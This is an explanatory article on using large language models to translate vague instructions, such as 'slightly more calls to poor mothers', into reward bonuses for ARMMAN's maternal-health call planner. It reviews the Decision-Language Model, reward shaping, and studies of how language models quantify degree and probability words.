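# Translating vague natural-language preferences into reward bonuses with large language models

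## Planners, rewards and instructions without numbers

Many public programmes have more people to help than their staff can reach, and some leave the weekly choice of whom to help to an automated planner, an algorithm that chooses actions over time to maximise the expected total of a numerical reward. The people who run these programmes state their priorities in words. Researchers have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to turn those words into terms of the reward, so that a request in ordinary language can change the planner's choices without anyone rewriting its mathematics by hand. One such term is a reward bonus, an amount added to the existing reward whenever the planner helps a member of a favoured group.

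Much of this work grew out of mMitra, a free service in India that phones pregnant women and new mothers with recorded health advice. ARMMAN, a non-profit for maternal and child health, runs it. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) puts the full course at 141 calls over 21 months, in the language and at the time of day that each woman chooses. Many women stop listening, and about 22% drop out within three months, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a history of the project that built ARMMAN's planner. A live call from a health worker can get some of them listening again, but health workers have time to call very few. In the first field trial, described in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), health workers made about 225 calls a week to a group of 7,668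 women, reaching roughly 3% of them.

Suppose a health worker looks at next week's call list and asks for slightly more calls to poor mothers. This request is invented, but in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call shifting priority towards disadvantaged groups a persistent challenge at ARMMAN that the earlier planners did not address.

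### How the planner chooses whom to call

The planner tracks one fact about each mother from week to week, her state. She is "engaging" if she listened to at least one recorded message for more than 30 seconds that week, and "not engaging" otherwise. Each week there are two possible actions for each mother: a health worker calls her, or nobody does. Neither action fully determines her next state, so the planner uses transition probabilities, the chances that she moves from one state to another under a given action. Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so the planner estimates them from the listening records of earlier mothers and from what a woman reports when she enrols: her age, education, income bracket, number of children, and who in the family owns the phone.

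Each week, the reward is 1 for every mother who is engaging and 0 for every mother who is not. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later weeks counting somewhat less than earlier ones. Income is used only to predict how a mother will behave, since a week of engagement earns the same reward whether she is rich or poor.

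With thousands of such mothers and at most K calls a week, the problem becomes a restless bandit. In this model, named after slot machines, each mother is an "arm" that the planner can pull by calling her. The arms are restless because their states change whether or not anyone pulls them. The mothers share the budget of K calls, so a call to one is a call that another does not get. Computing the exact best policy for a large restless bandit is intractable, so ARMMAN's planner uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988.

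Imagine a subsidy λ that the planner collects in every week in which it leaves a certain mother alone. If the subsidy is small, calling her is still worth more. If it is large, leaving her alone is. The Whittle index is the smallest subsidy at which the two come out equal:

W(s) = inf { λ : Q(s, no call; λ) = Q(s, call; λ) }

Here s is the mother's current state, "inf" means the smallest such λ, and Q is the total expected reward, including subsidies, of taking the given action this week and the best actions afterwards. The planner computes the index for every mother and puts the K mothers with the highest values on the call list.

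If the planner looked only one week ahead, a mother's index would be the amount by which a call raises her chance of engaging. It would be 0.3 for a mother whose chance rises from 20% to 50%, and 0.05 for one whose chance rises from 85% to 90%. The real index also accounts for later weeks, which matters because some mothers start engaging again without a call, while others stay disengaged once they stop. Mate and colleagues simulated mixtures of the two kinds and found that a planner with a one-week view could do worse than calling women at random, whereas the Whittle policy did consistently well. In their field trial, about 48% of the women had less than a 20% chance of engaging again without a call.

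So the index measures how much difference a call makes, not need. In the first week of that trial, the planner made all its calls to women who were not engaging, and these women came from only four of the researchers' 40 clusters of similar women. In a comparison group, staff called women in order of enrolment and reached 20 clusters. A poor mother reaches the top of the list only if the estimates show that a call is likely to change her listening.

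### What the planner has achieved in use

ARMMAN began using the planner weekly in April 2022, under the name SAHELI. At the start of each week, the software produces a ranked list and divides it among the health workers according to their availability. Verma and colleagues report that it benefited more than 350,000 mothers during a project that ended in the summer of 2025. SAHELI's only objective has been listening, as *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) points out.

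The field trials are encouraging on that objective. Mate and colleagues divided 23,003 women at random into three groups and followed them for seven weeks. The group with planner-chosen calls had 32.0% fewer "engagement drops" (a count, summed over the weeks, of how far listening had fallen from its starting level) than the group with no extra calls (p = 0.044). The third group received the same number of calls in order of enrolment and had 5.2% fewer drops than the group with no extra calls, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The planner group had 28.3% fewer drops than the enrolment-order group, but this difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.098). In a later trial with 9,000 women, a version of the planner that trains its predictions for the quality of the resulting decisions cut engagement drops by 31%, compared with 10% for a version that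 trains them for accuracy alone.

It is less certain whether more listening leads to better health. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 34,453 women and surveyed some of them months later. In two of the three enrolment cohorts, 30.6% of the women in the planner's group were still taking calcium pills after delivery, against 24.4% of the comparison group, and more of them could give their baby's birth weight. Both differences are significant at the 5% level, but the paper's tables include 22 survey items, so chance alone would produce about one such result. Neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to the women in it already listening more at the start.

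In all of these trials, the planner used its original reward. Behari and colleagues tested rewards written from instructions, but only in a simulation they built from ARMMAN's data. The more a new reward changes an organisation's call list, therefore, the less the field evidence applies to its planner.

### A new reward or a bonus on the old one

The health worker's request can enter the planner in two places. One is the reward, which can be replaced with a new one. In Behari and colleagues' Decision-Language Model, a language model reads the instruction and writes the new reward function as computer code. One example in their paper rewards the planner only for women between 20 and 25. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example for an instruction that favours two groups. For each person in a good state, the planner receives a reward of 2 if she belongs to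 both groups, 1 if she belongs to only one, and 0 if she belongs to neither.

For ARMMAN, a reward of this type would count only poor mothers' engaging weeks. A request for "slightly more" would then put poor mothers first and leave the others whatever remained. A replacement reward could be less crude, giving, for instance, 1.1 for a poor mother's engaging week and 1 for any other. But the method does not require the language model to keep the old reward inside the new one, and Xiong and Tambe (2025) object in *VORTEX* that an organisation may lose an objective that took it years to work out.

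Their alternative is to keep the base reward, which the programme already uses, and have the language model write only an addition to it. In the ARMMAN case, the planner would still receive 1 for every engaging mother, plus a bonus b each time it put a poor mother on the call list. That raises poor mothers' scores relative to everyone else's. The main argument for the bonus is that it also keeps every other mother's listening in the calculation. But how much the old objective still matters depends on the size of b. If b is larger than anything a call could add in listening, the planner will fill the list with poor mothers first, just as it would under the crude replacement reward.

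Papers in this field call such a bonus a "shaping reward", which can mislead because classical reward shaping has the opposite aim. Classical reward shaping comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. Learning is slow when the reward arrives rarely or late, so engineers add a second reward F to the task reward R to guide the program. The program trains on R + F, but its makers still judge it by R alone, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A careless F can ruin the result. In a well-known 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

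Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Their answer is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before a step and s′ the state after it, Φ is any fixed function that assigns a number (a "potential") to each state, and γ is the discount factor, the number just below 1 by which each further step's reward shrinks. What the program gains by moving to a state of higher potential it pays back on leaving. Over a long run the terms cancel in pairs until only −Φ of the starting state remains, and since that is the same for every policy, the ranking of policies stays as it was. The riding in circles would have earned nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any addition of another form may change which policy is best, unless one assumes more about the problem.

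A bonus for calling poor mothers is deliberately of that other form, since the health worker's request would have failed if the call list had stayed the same. She therefore cannot judge the outcome by the base reward alone, the way the engineers in the classical case do.

### Two yardsticks

She needs two measures instead, task utility and coverage. Task utility is the total base reward a policy earns, excluding bonuses. For ARMMAN, it is the expected number of weeks each mother is engaged, summed over all mothers. Coverage is the share of all help that goes to a given group, here calls to poor mothers divided by total calls.

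With two measures, there is usually no single best policy. In an invented example with three policies, the first yields 1,000 engaging weeks and gives 30% of calls to poor mothers, the second yields 990 and gives 36%, and the third yields 985 and gives 34%. The second is better than the third on both measures, so a planner who cares about both has no reason to choose the third. The first and second form the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which no alternative does better on one measure without doing worse on another.

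Choosing between those two policies requires a trade-off weight, which sets how much task utility one may give up for a given gain in the stated preference. If a percentage point of coverage is worth two engaging weeks, the second policy is better, because its six extra points are worth 12 weeks and it gives up only 10. If a point is worth one week, the first is better. Xiong and Tambe use a weight between 0 and 1. They multiply task utility by the weight, and multiply the distance between the coverage a policy delivers and the coverage people want by one minus the weight.

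### What "slightly more calls to poor mothers" leaves open

The health worker has given neither a weight nor a target. An example instruction in *VORTEX* also tells the planner to favour elderly patients "slightly more", even at a marginal loss of short-term utility, without specifying how much more or how large a loss. The person or system that translates her sentence into a bonus has to decide at least four things.

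- Who counts as poor. ARMMAN records income brackets, but Verma and colleagues put about 90% of the women in mMitra below the World Bank's international poverty line. By that standard the instruction favours nearly everyone and changes next to nothing. She presumably has a narrower group in mind, and the sentence does not identify it.
- How much more, and more of what. The starting point could be the share of calls that poor mothers get now or their share of the women enrolled. Nor are calls the only thing to count. Xiong and Tambe's coverage measures help given, whereas Behari and colleagues look at each group's share of the good states that result. If calls to poor mothers work less well than other calls, the first figure can rise a good deal while the second barely moves.
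- At whose expense. The number of calls does not grow, so every extra call to a poor mother comes off someone else's. The losers may be people whom the instruction never mentions. In a *Balancing Act* simulation, the Decision-Language Model received the prompt "Prioritize agents with low income", and the reward it returned lowered the benefit to highly educated people, because income and education go together.
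- At what cost to the total. The health worker might accept the loss of ten engaging weeks and refuse the loss of a hundred, but she cannot tell from the call list which of the two she is asking for. It depends on the mothers near the cut-off. If the poor mothers just below it respond to a call almost as well as the women they would displace, the change costs very little. If they respond much less, the same number of extra calls costs a great deal.

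## How a language model writes a reward function from an instruction

Language models first supplied rewards for games and robots. The survey *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024) traces the idea to *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as the reward function. A user described the behaviour she wanted or gave a few examples. A learning program then played a game, software turned the outcome into text, and GPT-3 judged whether it fitted the user's description. The program received a reward of 1 if GPT-3 answered "yes" and 0 if it answered "no".

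One of the games was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. People struggle to name the exact percentage below which they would refuse, but they can easily pick out splits they would reject. Programs that learned from GPT-3's answers made the choice the user wanted about 90% of the time, against 67% for programs that learned from a conventional classifier given the same examples. In a pilot with ten people, users rated how well negotiating programs matched their preferred style. Programs trained in that style scored 3.72 out of 5, while those trained in the opposite style scored 1.56, though the opposite style is an easy baseline to beat.

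A yes-or-no reward has no room for degrees, which Kwon and colleagues list among its limits. It is also costly, because someone has to query the language model throughout training. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, avoided those queries by having GPT-4 write the reward before the robot moved. Engineers had prepared a stock of simple terms, and the reward was their weighted sum:

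R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ( rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ) )

Each r measures how far the robot is from one target, such as a certain body height. The number ψ is the target, n turns the gap into a penalty, and w is the weight of that penalty. GPT-4 first described the requested motion in words and then wrote code that set the targets and the weights. The method handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a method that combined ready-made movements.

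In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the simulator's source code and let it write rewards freely, 16 candidates at a time, instead of restricting it to a stock of terms. Their software trained a robot on each candidate and measured its success with a numerical score supplied with the task. GPT-4 then received the best candidate and a summary of how each part of that reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. This went on for five rounds. According to the abstract, the rewards outperform those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, but that figure appears to include ties, because the detailed results show equal or better performance on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total.

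Later work has mostly improved the search. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the rounds with a tree search that makes more use of earlier results. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) split the work among several model roles, including one that looks for novel rewards, one that makes cautious refinements and one that recombines the best rewards. The numerical score has remained, and *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) still defines the best reward as the one whose policy scores highest.

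A health worker who asks for slightly more calls to poor mothers has no such score. Ma and colleagues recognised that a score may miss what people want, or may not exist. In one experiment they replaced the score with a person, who described in words what was wrong with the way a simulated humanoid ran. Most of 20 viewers preferred the new gait to the original, although it was a little slower. In *Text2Reward* (2023), people's comments on a robot's behaviour also guided revisions to the reward function. The Decision-Language Model of Behari and colleagues uses no such score, and needs no human feedback after the first instruction.

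### The Decision-Language Model step by step

Behari and colleagues assume a function F that scores every policy on how well it meets the instruction. The system has to find a reward whose best policy scores as high as possible on F, without access to F. The researchers use F only afterwards, to grade the result.

1. **The prompt.** The language model, Google's Gemini Pro, receives the instruction, a numbered list of recorded characteristics (age bracket, language, education, phone owner, preferred call time, income bracket and so on) and hints for writing the code. The reward must fit on one line of Python, be positive, and increase when a woman goes from not engaging to engaging.
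2. **The candidates.** Gemini Pro writes two reward functions, each with a short explanation.
3. **Training.** For each candidate, a neural network learns whom to call by trial and error in a simulation. The researchers use this in place of the Whittle index, but the principle is close: the network pays a charge λ for every call, and the system adjusts λ to respect the budget.
4. **Outcomes by group.** The software simulates each finished policy and adds up the weeks in which women were engaging. It then reports each group's share of that total: P(g) = (engaging weeks of group g) / (engaging weeks of all women).
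5. **The choice.** Gemini Pro reads the instruction again, along with both rewards and their lists of shares, and names the better one. This step is called reflection.
6. **The next round.** The winner goes into the prompt as a best previous attempt, and Gemini Pro writes two new candidates. In the experiments the system stopped after two rounds, so it tried four rewards in all.

This loop produces one line of code that anyone who knows Python can check, which is an advantage over asking a chatbot for a call list.

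### One instruction and the reward written for it

One of the paper's instructions reads: "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." Gemini Pro wrote two candidates for it. In both, *state* is 1 if the woman is engaging that week and 0 otherwise, and each age condition is 1 if it fits her:

- A: `3 * state + 4 * state * (age 31–40 or 41–50 or 51–60)`
- B: `0.1 * state + 2 * state * (age 41–50 or 51–60)`

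The original code uses feature numbers instead of ages. Candidate A gives a reward of 7 for each week in which a woman over 30 engages and 3 for each week in which anyone else does. Candidate B gives 2.1 for a woman over 40 and 0.1 for anyone else. Both reward only the weeks in which a woman engages, so calling an older woman adds no extra reward unless she listens.

In simulation, women aged 51 to 60, the oldest bracket in the data, accounted for 28.17% of engaging weeks under A and 31.65% under B. Gemini Pro chose B, which is sensible if the aim is to favour the oldest women. But the instruction said "slightly", and the reflection prompt included neither their share of engaging weeks under the old reward nor their share of the women in the simulation. Gemini Pro could therefore tell that B favoured them more than A did, but not whether B favoured them slightly.

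The weights in candidate B, 0.1 and 2, are the same as those in the sample prompt's worked example. That example is for a different request, to favour women who are both older and richer, and its answer is `state * 0.1 + 2 * state * (…)`.

The signal that reflection relies on can be weak. When the instruction was to favour middle-aged Marathi speakers, one candidate made a favoured woman's engaging week worth 36 times anyone else's, while the other made it worth only twice anyone else's and covered a narrower age range. Yet the share of women aged 31 to 40 was 82.79% under the first and 81.90% under the second. Most engaging weeks in these simulations probably belong to women who would have listened without a call, so even a large change in the reward barely changes the shares. Differences of a percentage point or less could also be due to chance, and the prompt gives no margin of error.

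### A search over weights

Behari and colleagues also offer a theory of what the language model is doing. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features,

R(s, z) = w₁φ₁(s, z) + w₂φ₂(s, z) + …

where s is the woman's state, z her recorded characteristics, and each φ is 1 if she fits some description and 0 if she does not. They suppose that a true set of weights w* expresses what the person wants, and that only a few of these weights differ from zero. The language model uses general knowledge to decide which features matter, then tries out weights and keeps those whose outcomes look best.

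The candidate weights are powers αᵏ, where k is a whole number from −K to K. In the rewards that Gemini Pro wrote, α was often 10, which gives weights such as 0.1, 1 and 10. The search in the paper starts with every weight at its lowest value. It multiplies the first weight by α repeatedly until the outcomes stop improving, then moves on to the second. With two features and seven possible values for each, this search needs about 14 trials, compared with 49 to test every combination.

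To make adjusting one weight at a time reliable, the paper makes an assumption it calls monotonicity. If every weight in one set is at least as close to its true value as the same weight in another set, the language model must assign the first set's simulated outcomes a value at least as high as the second's. Under this assumption, the researchers prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can carry out the search and find the best weights on the grid.

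The proof shows that one could build such a transformer, but not that Gemini Pro is one, although the researchers conclude that "the LLM has the capability to correctly optimize reward weights". In their experiment, Gemini Pro had four tries, too few for the search they describe even with two features.

The monotonicity assumption can also fail, because it treats each weight separately, while the best policy depends on the ratio between them. Multiplying a whole reward by ten, for example, does not change which policy is best. Suppose the true weights are 0.1 for any woman's engaging week and 2 extra for a favoured woman's. Weights of 1 and 20 lead to the same policy and outcomes, so they must have the same value V as the true weights. If the first weight is then corrected to 0.1 and the second stays at 20, monotonicity requires V to be at least as high as before. But this reward makes a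 favoured woman's week worth 201 times anyone else's, while the true reward makes it worth 21 times as much. The assumption therefore fails if the judge prefers the outcomes of the true reward.

### The test on 16 instructions

For the test, Behari and colleagues wrote 16 instructions, each using the word "slight" or "slightly" to describe what it asks for. They also wrote a reference reward for each instruction to take the place of F. All 16 reference rewards give 0.1 for any engaging week, plus 2 if the woman belongs to the favoured group. A later section discusses whether a ratio of 21 to 1 is what anyone means by "slightly".

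The simulation used seven weeks of listening records from 7,668 mothers. Each run drew 48 of them, and each instruction had 200 runs with different random seeds. A policy's score is

(R − R_random) / (R_reference − R_random)

where R is what the policy earns under the reference reward. Choosing women at random scores 0, and a policy trained on the reference reward itself scores 1. In the text, the researchers give averages of 0.57 for ARMMAN's old fixed reward, 0.87 for the Decision-Language Model without reflection and 0.93 with it. The appendix table has 0.85 and 0.92 for the last two, a discrepancy too small to matter.

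The old reward doesn't depend on the instruction but still scores 0.57, more than halfway up the scale, so the gap above that score is the useful part to compare. Gemini Pro's first reward closes about 70% of the gap, and reflection raises this to about 84%.

The table shows the average score for each instruction, and the precision of the features in the rewards, which the next part explains.

| Favoured group | Old reward | Without reflection | With reflection | Precision without | Precision with |
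|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Low income | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Hindi speakers | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Low education | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Youngest and oldest | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Middle income | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| No phone of their own | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
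| Poor and young | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Middle-aged Marathi speakers | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Early and late workers | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Lowest incomes of all | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Early-morning calls, NGO-registered | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Late-morning calls, NGO-registered | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Afternoon calls, NGO-registered | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
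| Evening calls, NGO-registered | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| "Technically challenged" | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

With reflection, the system beat the old reward on all 16 instructions, each time by a statistically significant margin. Reflection itself was less dependable, raising the score significantly on eight instructions and lowering it on four. Behari and colleagues call such losses rare and of little practical importance, but they tested only for improvement. For "youngest and oldest" and for late-morning calls, the p-values of 0.999 and 0.985 are so close to 1 that a test for decline would have been significant.

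The worked example probably made the task easier than the averages suggest, because it already contains the weights 0.1 and 2 that every reference reward uses. If all 16 prompts included it, as the sample suggests, Gemini Pro could copy the weights and only had to find the features. Copying would not help in an organisation where nobody knows the right weights beforehand.

The other is the size of the simulation. In a draw of 48 women, a small group can be missing. In two of the paper's three transcripts, women aged 51 to 60 account for none of the engaging weeks, presumably because those draws contained no women of that age. A bonus for the oldest women has no effect in such a draw. ARMMAN's real lists, by contrast, contain thousands of women.

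### Did the model find the right features?

The scores don't show whether Gemini Pro favoured the right women, so Behari and colleagues also measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of features in Gemini Pro's reward that also appear in the reference reward. Recall is the share of features in the reference reward that also appear in Gemini Pro's. A reward that favours women over 30 when the reference favours only those over 50 has perfect recall but a precision of one third.

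The paper's table shows low precision on many instructions, although the paper describes both precision and recall as "consistently high" and calls language models very effective at extracting features. Without reflection, precision is below 0.5 on eight of the 16 instructions, and it is 0.04 on "technically challenged". Reflection raises two of the eight to 0.54 and leaves the other six below 0.5. Recall is better on most of these instructions, for example 0.84 with reflection for the oldest women and 0.72 for those with low incomes, so the models usually err by including too much.

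Gemini Pro did well when the instruction used terms from the feature list, such as a language, a time slot or registration with an NGO. It did worse when it had to work out who the instruction referred to. The instruction closest to the health worker's request was to focus slightly on the bottom 12.5% of the income distribution. About seven in ten of the features in the rewards for that instruction were not in the reference, even after reflection.

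Some of the low figures may be harmless. The reference for women without their own phone names two features, "husband owns the phone" and "family owns the phone". A reward that favours every woman for whom "woman owns the phone" is false would pick out the same people but score zero on precision. That could explain how this instruction reached a score of 0.97 with a precision of 0.11. Other low figures may come from debatable references. The researchers suggest that Gemini Pro sometimes substitutes features that tend to occur with the right ones.

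Even so, precision and score are only weakly related. The average score was 0.84 on the eight instructions where precision without reflection was below 0.5, and 0.87 on the other eight. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the reward names the group in the instruction.

Besides including the right features, the code must join them correctly with "and" and "or". Behari and colleagues measured this on the 12 instructions that involve several features. Among rewards that contained all the necessary features, between 62% and 90% joined them correctly, depending on the instruction.

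"Technically challenged" shows what can go wrong. The instruction asks the model to infer which women may have technical trouble reaching the phone, and the reference takes this to mean women who do not own one. In the paper's transcript, Gemini Pro chose the following reward over another candidate:

`(5 * (age 10–20) + 4 * (age 21–30) + 3 * (speaks Gujarati) + 2 * (family owns the phone) + 1) * state`

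The largest bonus goes to the youngest women, and the smallest goes to phone ownership. Behari and colleagues say that such ambiguous instructions may need further human input, and they expect health experts to monitor the group shares before anyone uses a policy. The shares would have been little help here, because no group's share differed by more than about one percentage point between the chosen reward and the rejected candidate, even though the two favoured quite different women. The mistake is obvious in the code, so an expert would do better to read the reward function itself.

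## How a language model puts a number on a word such as "slightly"

Given an instruction such as "slightly more calls to poor mothers", the language model must identify the group and decide how strongly to favour it. The precision figures above concern only identifying the group. Behari and colleagues' test shows little about how well the model decides the strength, because every instruction expressed a slight preference and every reference reward used the same weights.

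### What degree words mean to people

A degree word gives the strength of a preference without a number, and the amount it implies depends on what the speaker is comparing. Linguists often treat an adjective such as "expensive" as true of anything that costs more than a threshold θ, which the listener infers from context. "Very" raises θ. *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones* (Bennett and Goodman, 2015) describes one account in which it does so by narrowing the comparison class, the set of things the speaker has in mind. A very expensive laptop is then expensive even among expensive laptops. "Very" adds a few dollars to θ for a cup of coffee and a great many for a space station.

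"Slightly more calls" has the same problem. Suppose poor mothers get 30% of 225 weekly calls. A rise to 32% sounds slight to someone who thinks in percentages, but it means four or five more calls a week, which a health worker might not notice.

Psychologists have nevertheless looked for a number that belongs to each degree word. Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, argued from people's ratings that an adverb multiplies the intensity of the adjective it modifies:

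intensity("slightly bad") = c × intensity("bad")

Here c is a factor for "slightly" that stays the same whichever adjective follows. If c were 0.5 (an invented value), "slightly bad" would be half as bad as "bad", and "slightly good" half as good as "good". The claim was limited from the start to a certain class of words, and in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components* (1955), Cliff planned to use the law itself to decide which words belong to that class.

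The linguist Nouwen points out that the multiplier need not be part of the adverb's meaning. Bennett and Goodman propose that words such as "very" and "extremely" add nothing to the literal meaning, and that listeners infer strength from the effort of saying a longer or rarer word. To test this, they asked 30 people to guess the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers described with 40 different intensifiers, and analysed the answers of 29. Each extra syllable raised the guess by about 9%, and rarer words raised it too. But length and rarity together explained only 1.5% of the variation in the prices (on a logarithmic scale). Adding who was answering and which object they were pricing raised this to 72%, so much of the variation came from the person and the object. The words may still account for more than 1.5% of the variation, since they differ in more than length and rarity.

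Other evidence counts against a fixed multiplier. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) compares how positive or negative a word seems with and without a modifier. Most degree adverbs made little difference, and many made some words seem more positive and others more negative. "Highly" was the only intensifier that reliably made positive words more positive.

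Even a reliable multiplier would not be enough to quantify the health worker's request, because "more calls to poor mothers" contains no number to multiply.

### Probability words in people and in 19 models

The best measurements of vague words concern probability. Mosteller and Youtz pooled 20 studies in which people put numbers on 52 expressions such as "likely" and "almost certain". People broadly agreed on most of them. The main exception was "possible", for which answers clustered near zero and near 50%, so few people gave a number close to the average of about 37%. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, although opposites should add up to 100%.

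*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 11 of these expressions on 19 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model gave a whole number from 0 to 100 for each expression, ten times. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people for the other expressions, with the largest gap for "possible", which they put at about 51%. Their numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to almost 96%, so they used the scale more symmetrically than people do. The human figures are decades old, so some of the gap could come from changes in how people use the words.

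Asking for a short explanation along with the number made most models' own answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. For "possible", however, several of the stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave nearly the same number every time when they could answer only with a number, but their answers varied more when they also had to explain them. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the explanation brought out different readings of the word, though they did not test whether the answers fell into two clusters, as people's do. If they are right, a model can give a consistent number for a word that it could also interpret differently.

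Explanations also caused obvious mistakes in smaller models. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes put "impossible" at 50%, and at least once at 90%. In one trial, gpt-oss-20b put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how likely someone was to type the prompt.

In a further test, the researchers gave a model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's final number differed from the original by 4.5 points on average, Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, and four of the smaller models did worse than that.

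All of this concerns words used alone, but the health worker's "slightly more" describes a change from a starting point. Petridis and colleagues did not test comparisons, and they note that "more likely" could mean a move from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 90%.

### "Slightly" as an instruction to act

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, studied degree words in commands, which is closer to the planner's situation. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, controlled how a team of architects divided its time among three tasks. Tabach told the model that architects should spend "slightly more time on innovation", and the model had to set the share of time for innovation. Tabach tested ten degree words, from "slightly" to "drastically", over 6,620 runs in all.

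When the prompt left out the current share, the model returned a share of 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", in all 30 runs for each word at the most predictable setting. It returned only 45% for "moderately", although it is a stronger word. The words stronger than "moderately" produced higher shares, up to 70% for "dramatically" and "drastically".

The 50% is hard to interpret because Tabach did not test the request without a degree word. The model could produce 50% for every request for "more". Either way, 50% would be a poor translation of the health worker's sentence. If poor mothers had 30% of the calls, a 50% share would be an increase of two thirds.

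In a second set of runs, the prompt stated the current share. Overall, this starting share affected the answers far more than the word did. In separate tests, the starting share explained 78% of the variation in the rank order of the answers, and the word explained 8%. But the word mattered more when the starting share was 25% or less, explaining 65% of the variation, while the starting share explained 13%. For starting shares from 32% to 75%, the word explained 7% and the starting share 88%. When the starting share was 75%, all ten words led to the same answer, 80%.

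When the share was already 89%, there was little room to raise it, and the model's behaviour became erratic. The weak words still produced small increases. With "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", the model changed nothing in any of 30 runs, usually replying that the three shares had to add up to 100%. "Dramatically" had the same effect in 29 runs out of 30. "Drastically", which a user might consider a synonym, led to a refusal in only two runs and otherwise to a share of about 91%.

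Some dependence on the starting point is sensible, since a slight increase from 5% and a slight increase from 75% need not be the same size. Tabach did not compare the model with people, so we don't yet know how much its behaviour departs from ordinary usage. People might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same instruction. The results come from one model, whose 15-point error in the number-to-word test was more than twice that of Opus 4.5, a larger model in the same family. A stronger model might separate the words better.

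### Asking the model for the weights

A system can also ask the language model for a complete list of weights, rather than a single share or a piece of reward code. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) did this in *Promptable Behaviors*, with a simulated robot that looks for objects in a house. The robot's reward was a weighted sum of five objectives (saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe), and the weights added up to 1. The researchers drew the weights at random throughout training, so the finished policy could follow any set of weights without retraining.

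A user then described a situation, for instance that a child was asleep and the robot had to be quiet. ChatGPT received the description with definitions of the five objectives and returned five weights. Some versions also included six worked examples from six human experts, an instruction to reason step by step, or both.

Hwang and colleagues compared the results with weights chosen by human experts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they favour entirely different objectives. They also tried methods without a language model, in which people steered the robot themselves or compared examples of its behaviour. For some methods, participants read a situation, saw one route generated for it and another for a different situation, and chose the better fit. Choosing at random would give a win rate of 0.5.

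| Source of the weights | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, plain request | 0.530 | not tested |
| ChatGPT, six examples | 0.529 | not tested |
| ChatGPT, step-by-step reasoning | 0.614 | 0.600 |
| ChatGPT, examples and reasoning | 0.482 | not tested |
| One human demonstration | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| 50 comparisons of single routes | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two routes | 0.935 | 0.650 |
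| 10 comparisons of groups of five routes | 0.862 | 0.588 |

ChatGPT's similarity scores are weaker than they look. Half of the examples in the prompt give 0.6 to one objective and 0.1 to each of the others. If the experts' weights for the test situations followed that pattern, giving all five objectives equal weight would score 0.71, higher than every version of ChatGPT. Equal weights would score 0.45, lower than every version, if the experts put all the weight on one objective.

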